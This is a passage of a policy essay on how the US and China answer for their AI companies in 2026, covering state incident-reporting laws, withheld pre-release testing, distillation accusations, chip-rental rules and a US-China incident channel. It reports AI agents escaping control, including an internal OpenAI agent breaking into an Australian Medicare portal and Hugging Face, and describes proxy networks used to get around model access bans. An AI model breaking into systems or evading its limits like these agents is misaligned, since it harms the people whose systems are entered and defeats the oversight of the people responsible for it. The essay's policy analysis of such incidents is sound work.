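American states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the audit requirement as the first in any state.

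These laws count as regulation because they bind private companies. The Medicare case gives an idea of how much they might help. The table is based on the assumptions that each deadline started when OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and that the company told Australia when it told the state.

| Rule | Latest date for notice | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Notice on the day of discovery | 11 August | 54 |
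| New York's 72 hours | 14 August | 57 |
| California's 15 days | 26 August | 69 |
| What OpenAI did | 10 September | 84 |

Even under the strictest of these rules, Australia would not have been told for nearly eight weeks, because most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the incident. A duty to monitor agents while they work would have helped more than a shorter reporting deadline. The table also makes the state laws look more useful than they are. They cover only serious incidents, which might not include a minor break-in at a statistics portal, and the reports go to state officials, who have no obligation to notify the Australian government.

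The state laws do less for a rival worried about a training run. Harrow could comply with all of them and still start its run, because none requires a company to ask permission for a run or announce it in advance. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. A rival also can't bargain with California or New York, since American states have no power to make treaties. But the published frameworks let foreigners read what each company has promised. The Illinois audits may be more valuable, because an outsider will check whether the company kept its promises.

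Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, following Florida in June. Their complaints are mainly about ChatGPT's effects on children and other users, according to Tech Policy Press in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). California's suit of 16 November alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

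If California wins, companies would have to pay when their agents escape, even if nobody intended the escape. Patel's standard does not cover unintended escapes. The case could also put internal documents into the public record, where foreign intelligence services can read them. But it will probably take years, so a rival with an eight-week deadline would get nothing from it in time, and a judge may seal the most revealing documents.

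### Control without ownership

The federal government has used its strongest powers over AI companies for purposes other than restraining them. It has so far not taken over any of these companies, despite calls for public ownership, but it has twice put heavy pressure on Anthropic.

The first time was in February 2026, when the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk for limiting what the military could do with its models. Courts have since split over whether the designation was lawful.

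A rival could read this dispute in two ways. Anthropic refused the Pentagon and took it to court, which is good evidence that American AI companies are not simply an arm of the state. Chinese military researchers who assume they are would have to explain the lawsuit. But the dispute also showed what the Pentagon wanted the models for. Patell and Guest worry that a government will acquire whatever an independent company builds, and here the government punished a company for limiting how the government could use its models. A rival that fears domination would give the second reading more weight, because it concerns the state's intentions, while the next ruling could end the company's independence.

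The designation was unrelated to making training safer or slower. But most of the dispute took place in public, so foreign governments could learn more from it than from an unpublicized contract. They could follow the judgments and see what American courts would let the Pentagon do.

In the second case, the American government used sweeping export controls to limit foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models for a time, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that often portrays Washington as protectionist, but the claim came from a British newspaper, and other events that month fit the same pattern.

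Export controls suit a government that wants to keep a capability for itself. They limit the tools available to foreign hackers, which is a reasonable aim. They also prevent foreign researchers from testing the model, so other governments have to estimate its abilities from benchmarks and rumours. A rival also learns from the controls that the White House considers the model a strategic asset.

The episode also makes it harder for Washington to claim later that an AI company is beyond its control, since it can cut off the company's foreign users. An American lawyer would insist that the power to block exports doesn't include the power to stop training. An angry foreign government might reject that distinction, just as the Geneva arbitrators refused to accept weak British law as an excuse for the *Alabama*.

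### Who chose the secrecy?

Several American companies became less open in 2026. Each case counts as concealment only if the government caused it.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The Financial Times report that Chen and Li cite mentions fears inside the British government that companies were falling into line with the Trump administration's protectionism. Those fears were a suspicion about Anthropic's motives and did not prove that anyone in Washington had asked the company to leave the institute out.

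Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation, "because they're American companies." For Anthropic this was the second model in a month (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). By 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was saying that the institute would continue to get models before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

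The September request is the clearest example of American concealment, though a mild one. The government pushed its companies to keep something from a foreign state, but only for a few weeks and only for models the public would soon be able to use. The motive may also have been innocent, since a host government may reasonably want to examine a dangerous model before anyone else does. The June executive order had already asked companies to give American officials up to 30 days to do so.

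The British tests did not directly benefit China, so it lost nothing directly when they stopped, but it may lose out in the longer term. China is unlikely to trust American tests of American models, and American companies are unlikely to let Chinese inspectors in. An allied institute with its own staff and budget is one of the few bodies whose tests both sides might accept. It would be much less useful in that role if the White House could suspend its access with a request.

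METR received internal data from Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in early November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic, apparently acting alone, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up.

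That is a sensible reason, and it may even be good for safety, but it creates a problem for deterrence. Chinese officials can read that an American company is accelerating and that AI is responsible for much of the acceleration, which is an early form of the intelligence recursion that is the danger sign under MAIM. They can't read the details that would tell them whether the process is close to running without people. A frightened government could take the redactions as evidence that the missing pages are alarming. The report is still better than none, because METR saw the evidence and published a numerical estimate under its own name. Otherwise, a rival would have to get its estimate from spies, who may have a reason to exaggerate.

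According to Axios in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI also have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe the internal models can be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements might slow its releases, while Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

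The Medicare breach supports Anthropic's point. The agent that entered the portal was an internal model without the usual safeguards of a public one, and Australians first heard of it because of the breach. If a company stops releasing models but still lets them use the internet, foreigners can no longer see the models but are still at risk from them. If the work on Harrow's most capable model stayed entirely inside the company, the rival would have no product to test and no release date to watch for, and might detect only the electricity use and an occasional intrusion.

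Here too the companies chose to keep the models secret, mostly for safety reasons. A rival government may not care about the reason, because a company's secrecy affects foreign monitoring in the same way as secrecy ordered by a government, and the host government can later adopt it simply by not ending it. The American government could reduce this problem by telling other governments that the models exist and what tests they have passed, without giving anyone access to them.

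OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing cases in which its models act without authorization, and said it had paused some work with its most capable models while it checked its controls. Both are useful signs of restraint, but the company can end the pause whenever it likes, without an outside inspector's approval.

### No clear disowning yet

No American official seems to have dismissed responsibility for an AI firm as Yair Lapid did for NSO, which he called a private company whose conduct had nothing to do with the state. Washington's silence about the Medicare breach had a fairly similar effect in practice, since it left OpenAI to apologize and Australia to clean up. Unlike a denial, though, silence leaves a government free to decide later whether to accept responsibility.

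The United States could have made a good case for disowning OpenAI. Stone reports that OpenAI's agents had also tried to break into American government sites. A state rarely hacks its own agencies, so this would be strong evidence that Washington had not ordered the attacks.

The White House's other claims would make such a denial harder. It asked to see models before the British did because the companies were American, and it announced a force to keep America ahead in superintelligence. A foreign government that wanted to hold Washington responsible could quote these statements as evidence that the United States treats the companies as national assets.

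The administration has come closer to open defence, but of the AI race with China rather than of any particular incident. Bessent told an audience in September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to Chen and Li. American officials have not threatened to retaliate if another country penalizes an American lab for its agents' conduct. Their objections to Australian rules concerned social media and came before the Medicare disclosure, so they are poor evidence of what Washington would do if Australia prosecuted OpenAI.

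### Foreign pressure and domestic politics

It is hard to find an American act in 2026 that resulted from a foreign government's complaint about an AI lab. The state laws in California and Illinois came before Australia disclosed the breach. Trump had also announced his plans for a task force before Canberra could have put any pressure on him, since the ABC News report on liability mentions them on the day Albanese spoke. The accord came about a week later, soon enough to suggest a connection, but by then the Hugging Face break-in had been in the news for two months, Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry, and Anthropic's chief executive had publicly called for a slower pace of development.

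Domestic politics explains more. The attorneys general were suing over harm to their own residents. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), AI was a newly prominent issue in the November elections, and candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Trump made his remark about guardrails at about the time of the vote, but none of this shows that he changed his mind because of the election. Escaped agents also worried many people who had no interest in the election.

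Foreign countries did influence American policy as competitors. Fear of falling behind China shaped Trump's condition on guardrails, and the export controls and the request about British testing were attempts to control what foreigners could get. This influence pushed toward less openness. Britain may be an exception, since its minister was able to promise continued access within three weeks of the White House request. British officials may have argued successfully for that access, or the American review may have finished.

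No foreign government gave the United States a deadline in 2026 or attached a penalty to missing one, so the year's events mostly show how it behaves when it isn't being threatened. They also suggest how it might respond to a threat. Many American voters, state officials and AI executives want stricter rules, and pressure on Britain and West Germany worked better when people at home wanted the same thing. A Chinese request for faster warnings about escaped agents would fit well with laws that California and New York have passed, but an ultimatum to stop a training run would probably lead some of the Americans who want stricter rules to defend the company.

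## How China has responded over its AI firms

China faced a more direct accusation in 2026 than the United States did. American officials said that leading Chinese AI companies were copying American models on a huge scale, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

### Accusations of copying

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This is much cheaper than starting from scratch and doesn't require the strong model's weights.

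On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, sent federal departments a memorandum titled *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, he accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of using networks of proxy accounts and tricks to get around models' restrictions. Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) presented the memo as a promise to punish offenders, though the memo itself imposed no penalties. The Next Web reported that Kratsios told departments to share intelligence with American developers, help them defend themselves and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable.

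The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a tougher measure, a bill that would make the government assess such copying, publish a list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions that their companies had bought in bulk. They also used a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations" to get around bans on users in China,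 and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. The agencies said this copying was the core of the companies' development strategy, but accepted that distillation can be a legitimate research technique.

The agencies wrote cautiously that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness," and awareness is much less than direction. Beijing had certainly heard the general allegation by late April, when the White House published it. West Germany also knew about the Libyan plant for years but had not ordered any company to help build it.

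American companies probably hold much of the evidence in their records. ASIS, a security industry association, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic told the House Foreign Affairs Committee they had detected such activity from China on their platforms. Chen and Li complained in Global Times that the September advisory offered no evidence. The agencies did describe the methods in some detail, but an outsider can't check the accusation against DeepSeek without the companies' logs.

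### Beijing's answer

China replied the next day through two ministries. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she had not read the specific reports but urged Washington not to make unfounded accusations, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026) reports that she credited the country's progress in AI to its "high level of self-reliance" and to open cooperation.

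Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported a much fuller answer from the Commerce Ministry. A spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a normal, neutral technique that companies everywhere use. The spokesperson added that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry was open to "constructive and professional discussions," but promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies.

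China's response was closer to open defence than to any of the other four responses, though China also denied the specific charge. The ministry called distillation legitimate and threatened to retaliate against a penalty, but it never acknowledged that the six companies had done what the agencies described. The Americans objected mainly to disguised accounts, broken terms of use and the scale of the copying, while the ministry defended the technique in general.

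Beijing also did not disown the companies, though it could easily have called DeepSeek a private business, as Israel's foreign minister did with NSO, and told Washington to take its complaint to the courts. Chen and Li quote the closest thing to a disavowal, from the Beijing academic Liu Wei, who objected to linking companies' technical work to the Chinese government and its military. Official spokespeople instead treated the companies' success as China's own and promised to retaliate on their behalf, which gave foreign analysts another reason to see the companies as part of the state.

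Openly defending its firms usually makes it harder for a government to back down, but Beijing's offer of talks made this easier. Beijing had promised countermeasures only if the United States acted first, and it had described the dispute as a technical and commercial one that specialists could discuss. It could later have accepted limits on disguised accounts while still claiming that distillation is normal.

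Beijing had never defended hacking in this way, but distillation is easier to defend because American companies do it too. According to Chen and Li, the Commerce Ministry had made this point in July, and nearly 200 American startups had urged their own government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models. Chinese models had also been used more than American ones for 19 straight weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. OpenRouter is only part of the market, but this usage means a crackdown would also hurt some Americans.

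The penalties had also been light. By September, Washington had issued a memo, an advisory and some warnings about sanctions. In the constructed example, the host does best to defend the firm openly when the threatened penalty is small. China's choice fits that prediction, but it is weak evidence for the model, because a government that believed its companies had done nothing wrong would have responded the same way.

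### A demand to stop copying

The dispute over distillation is a poor guide to how China would respond to a threat against a training run. The American complaint is partly commercial. In the memo, Kratsios argued that copying lets foreign companies sell products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, ASIS reported. The complaint is also partly about security, since a company that copies a model can leave out its safeguards. According to the September advisory, the copying could also improve Chinese military and cyberattack capabilities.

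But these officials wanted Chinese companies to stop copying American models. They did not demand that the companies stop building their own, or threaten to sabotage a data centre if they refused. If Beijing had agreed, it would have lost time and money but kept its AI programme, whereas Harrow's host would have to give up the run itself.

Beijing's refusal to publicly concede a fairly small point is somewhat discouraging, because it would probably be less willing to concede a large one under the same pressure. Nobody knows what it would do under much heavier pressure, and it might prefer one quiet concession on a dangerous project to many public ones about its companies' business methods.

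In this dispute, China was also trying to catch up, whereas MAIM is mostly about a state that might pull far ahead. Copying may even make deterrence more stable because, as Delaney argued about stolen models, a follower that stays close has little need to attack. Distillation also leaves traces on the leader's servers. Arnold used DeepSeek's R1 as an example of progress that American officials failed to see coming, but the agencies now say that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on outputs from American models. If so, American companies may have had some of the warning signs in their logs.

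Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use. A Chinese company can't query a model that an American lab keeps for its own research, so the gap could widen without Chinese companies being able to close it by copying. By November, American labs were debating this kind of internal use. Better defences against distillation would have a similar effect, though American companies have good reasons to want them.

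### Controls at home

China's domestic controls on its AI industry have served purposes other than satisfying Washington. In early 2025, more than a year before the White House memo, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets or that American authorities might detain them and use them as bargaining chips.

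In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would review Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. The review was to cover Chinese rules on exports, technology transfers and overseas investment. A company that moves abroad may therefore still have to answer to its original host government, and the same might be true of Harrow if it left.

China has restricted exports of some AI techniques since 2020, including the kind of recommendation algorithm TikTok uses. Its leading companies still publish the weights of many of their models. In its reply to the September advisory, the Commerce Ministry cited this openness as evidence of China's good faith and stressed that American companies could use the models too.

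Unusually, foreigners can download a finished Chinese model and test it thoroughly, but they have fewer chances to talk to the people building the next one. The state's travel advice is a mild form of concealment, because it encourages researchers to keep their work from foreigners. This is bad for stability, and publishing weights can't fully make up for it, because a rival worried about an intelligence recursion needs to know what a lab is working on now.

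Domestic aims explain these measures better than foreign blame does. The measures keep people, companies and techniques in China, as a government would want if it saw AI as a national asset, and none of them restricts distillation. Foreign pressure may still have had an indirect effect, because the fear of detention and the wish to be self-sufficient both grew out of the rivalry with the United States. In July Asia Times described a consensus among Chinese commentators that more American controls would only push Chinese companies to build their own AI ecosystem. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted the April memo as a sign of American unease about China's advances, especially its open-source models. Officials who see the complaint this way have little reason to think stricter rules on copying would satisfy Washington.

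### The rule on rented chips

American export controls had long restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese labs could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. From 19 November, a new rule narrows this route by requiring a licence for advanced chips meant for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

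The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Moonshot may keep some access, though, because the government can grant licences.

The rule took effect the day Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts thought the new chip curbs would test the two countries' fragile détente. The disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the meeting, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

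But the Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains no complaint about chips. Xi asked both sides to address each other's trade concerns, and his clearest warning was about Taiwan. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the financial news site BigGo Finance, reports that the leaders also agreed to maintain their trade truce.

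Beijing's reaction was much milder than the Commerce Ministry had threatened in September, possibly because the threat covered only measures justified as a response to distillation, and Washington could describe the chip rule as closing a loophole in its export controls. Beijing may also have valued the truce more than access to rented chips, or have been preparing a later response. If it never imposes the countermeasures, American officials may take its next threat less seriously.

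The rule also gives the companies little reason to change their behaviour, because the penalty hardly depends on it, as in the constructed example. The rule applies to Chinese companies in general, so a lab that stopped copying American models would still need a foreign data centre with a licence.

Suppose that distillation is worth 10 to a Chinese lab and rented chips are worth 50. If the lab has a 90% chance of losing the chips when it distils and an 80% chance when it doesn't, stopping saves it only 5 on average:

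(0.9 − 0.8) × 50 = 5.

The lab would therefore continue. If American officials instead punished only companies they had caught, the chance of punishment might be 70% if the lab continued and 10% if it stopped. Stopping would then save the lab 30, so it would be worthwhile. The House bill is closer to this approach because it would list and sanction particular companies. The bill would work only if a company could get off the list by stopping, and proving that it had stopped might be difficult.

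Losing the chips could also make distillation more attractive. The agencies wrote that copying makes development faster and cheaper, and a lab with less computing power needs those savings more. *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026) reports that in early December Congress was considering even tighter controls in its annual defence bill.

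The rule's effect on deterrence is mixed. Slower progress in China gives the United States more time before it has to worry about a Chinese bid for dominance. But it may also convince Chinese leaders that they are falling behind permanently, which is when a preventive attack would look most attractive to them.

Washington may also lose some leverage. Chinese labs' rental of American chips overseas unintentionally worked somewhat like the chip escrow that Patell and Guest proposed, because the United States could have threatened to cut the labs off if China started a dangerous project. Once it has cut them off for other reasons, it can no longer make that threat, and the labs will do more of their work on chips inside China, where foreigners can see less of it.

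### The dialogue and the incident channel

While they argued about copying and chips, the two governments also agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to set up talks on AI, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That gives Americans a good reason to attend, but it may also make Chinese officials careful about what they say.

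China's Commerce Ministry announced that the first session of the China-US dialogue on AI took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke for the American side. Trade officials can offer concessions on tariffs or chips in return for restraint, and agreements about hidden conduct often need such concessions. These officials may be less useful when someone has to judge urgently whether a runaway AI agent is part of a military attack.

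Kelly, Mishra and Murphy observed in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the September state visit to Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet with two commitments, and Beijing published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American text establishes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026," and a channel for "SI incidents." The Chinese text establishes an AI dialogue, with the next exchange "in November 2026," and a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same terms.

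The White House said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text doesn't use the term. This is a little awkward, because people who may have to pass on an urgent warning should at least agree on what it is about. Berkowitz also notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

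The November round may not have happened on time. On 8 October a reporter asked Mao Ning when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would take part. She referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's short Chinese news item *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command.

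A week later the talks were still due and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. Xinhua's account mentions no separate session of the dialogue. BigGo Finance reported that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails," and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Xinhua's account doesn't mention the guardrails, so it would be unwise to rely on them. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on what the two countries should discuss next, still described the next round as set for November, so the round had apparently not taken place by then.

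### Who would answer for a company

Neither China nor the United States has accepted a duty to answer for its AI companies. Both texts provide for an exchange of views and a way to communicate, but neither mentions companies. Bessent went slightly further, saying the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A government can give such a warning without accepting blame for the incident or any obligation to pay for the damage.

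The channel will still make it harder for a government to claim that what its companies' agents do abroad is none of its business, because it will have agreed to pass on warnings about AI incidents. If it stays silent about a serious incident, the other side will ask whether it knew.

The government may honestly not know. A hotline between governments would not have helped OpenAI notice the Medicare breach sooner. The hotline needs domestic rules that make companies monitor their agents and report quickly. The US federal government would also have to arrange to receive the reports companies send to state officials.

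Some people close to the Chinese government seem to want firmer obligations. Chinese participants in the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to deal with specific questions in the next round, in November. The account's commentary, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggested that the two governments first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents they had to report, how quickly, what information they would share, and what would happen if one of them failed to report.

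The last of these would come closest to making a government answerable for its companies. It would judge a host by the care it had taken, as the Geneva tribunal judged Britain over the *Alabama*. A host would be at fault if it learned that a company's agent had escaped and didn't disclose it, but it wouldn't have to guarantee that no agent ever escaped. Beijing has not officially proposed this, and Washington might resist it. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com. Yuyuan Tantian also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that California could build trust with China first while the federal government moved more slowly. California could share its experience of incident reporting, but it couldn't commit the United States to anything.

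Even with firm reporting rules, the channel would mainly help with accidents, because a training run that goes according to plan isn't an incident, even if it frightens a rival. If a Chinese or American company were about to do what Harrow plans, the other government could use the channel to ask about it, but the host government wouldn't have to reply.
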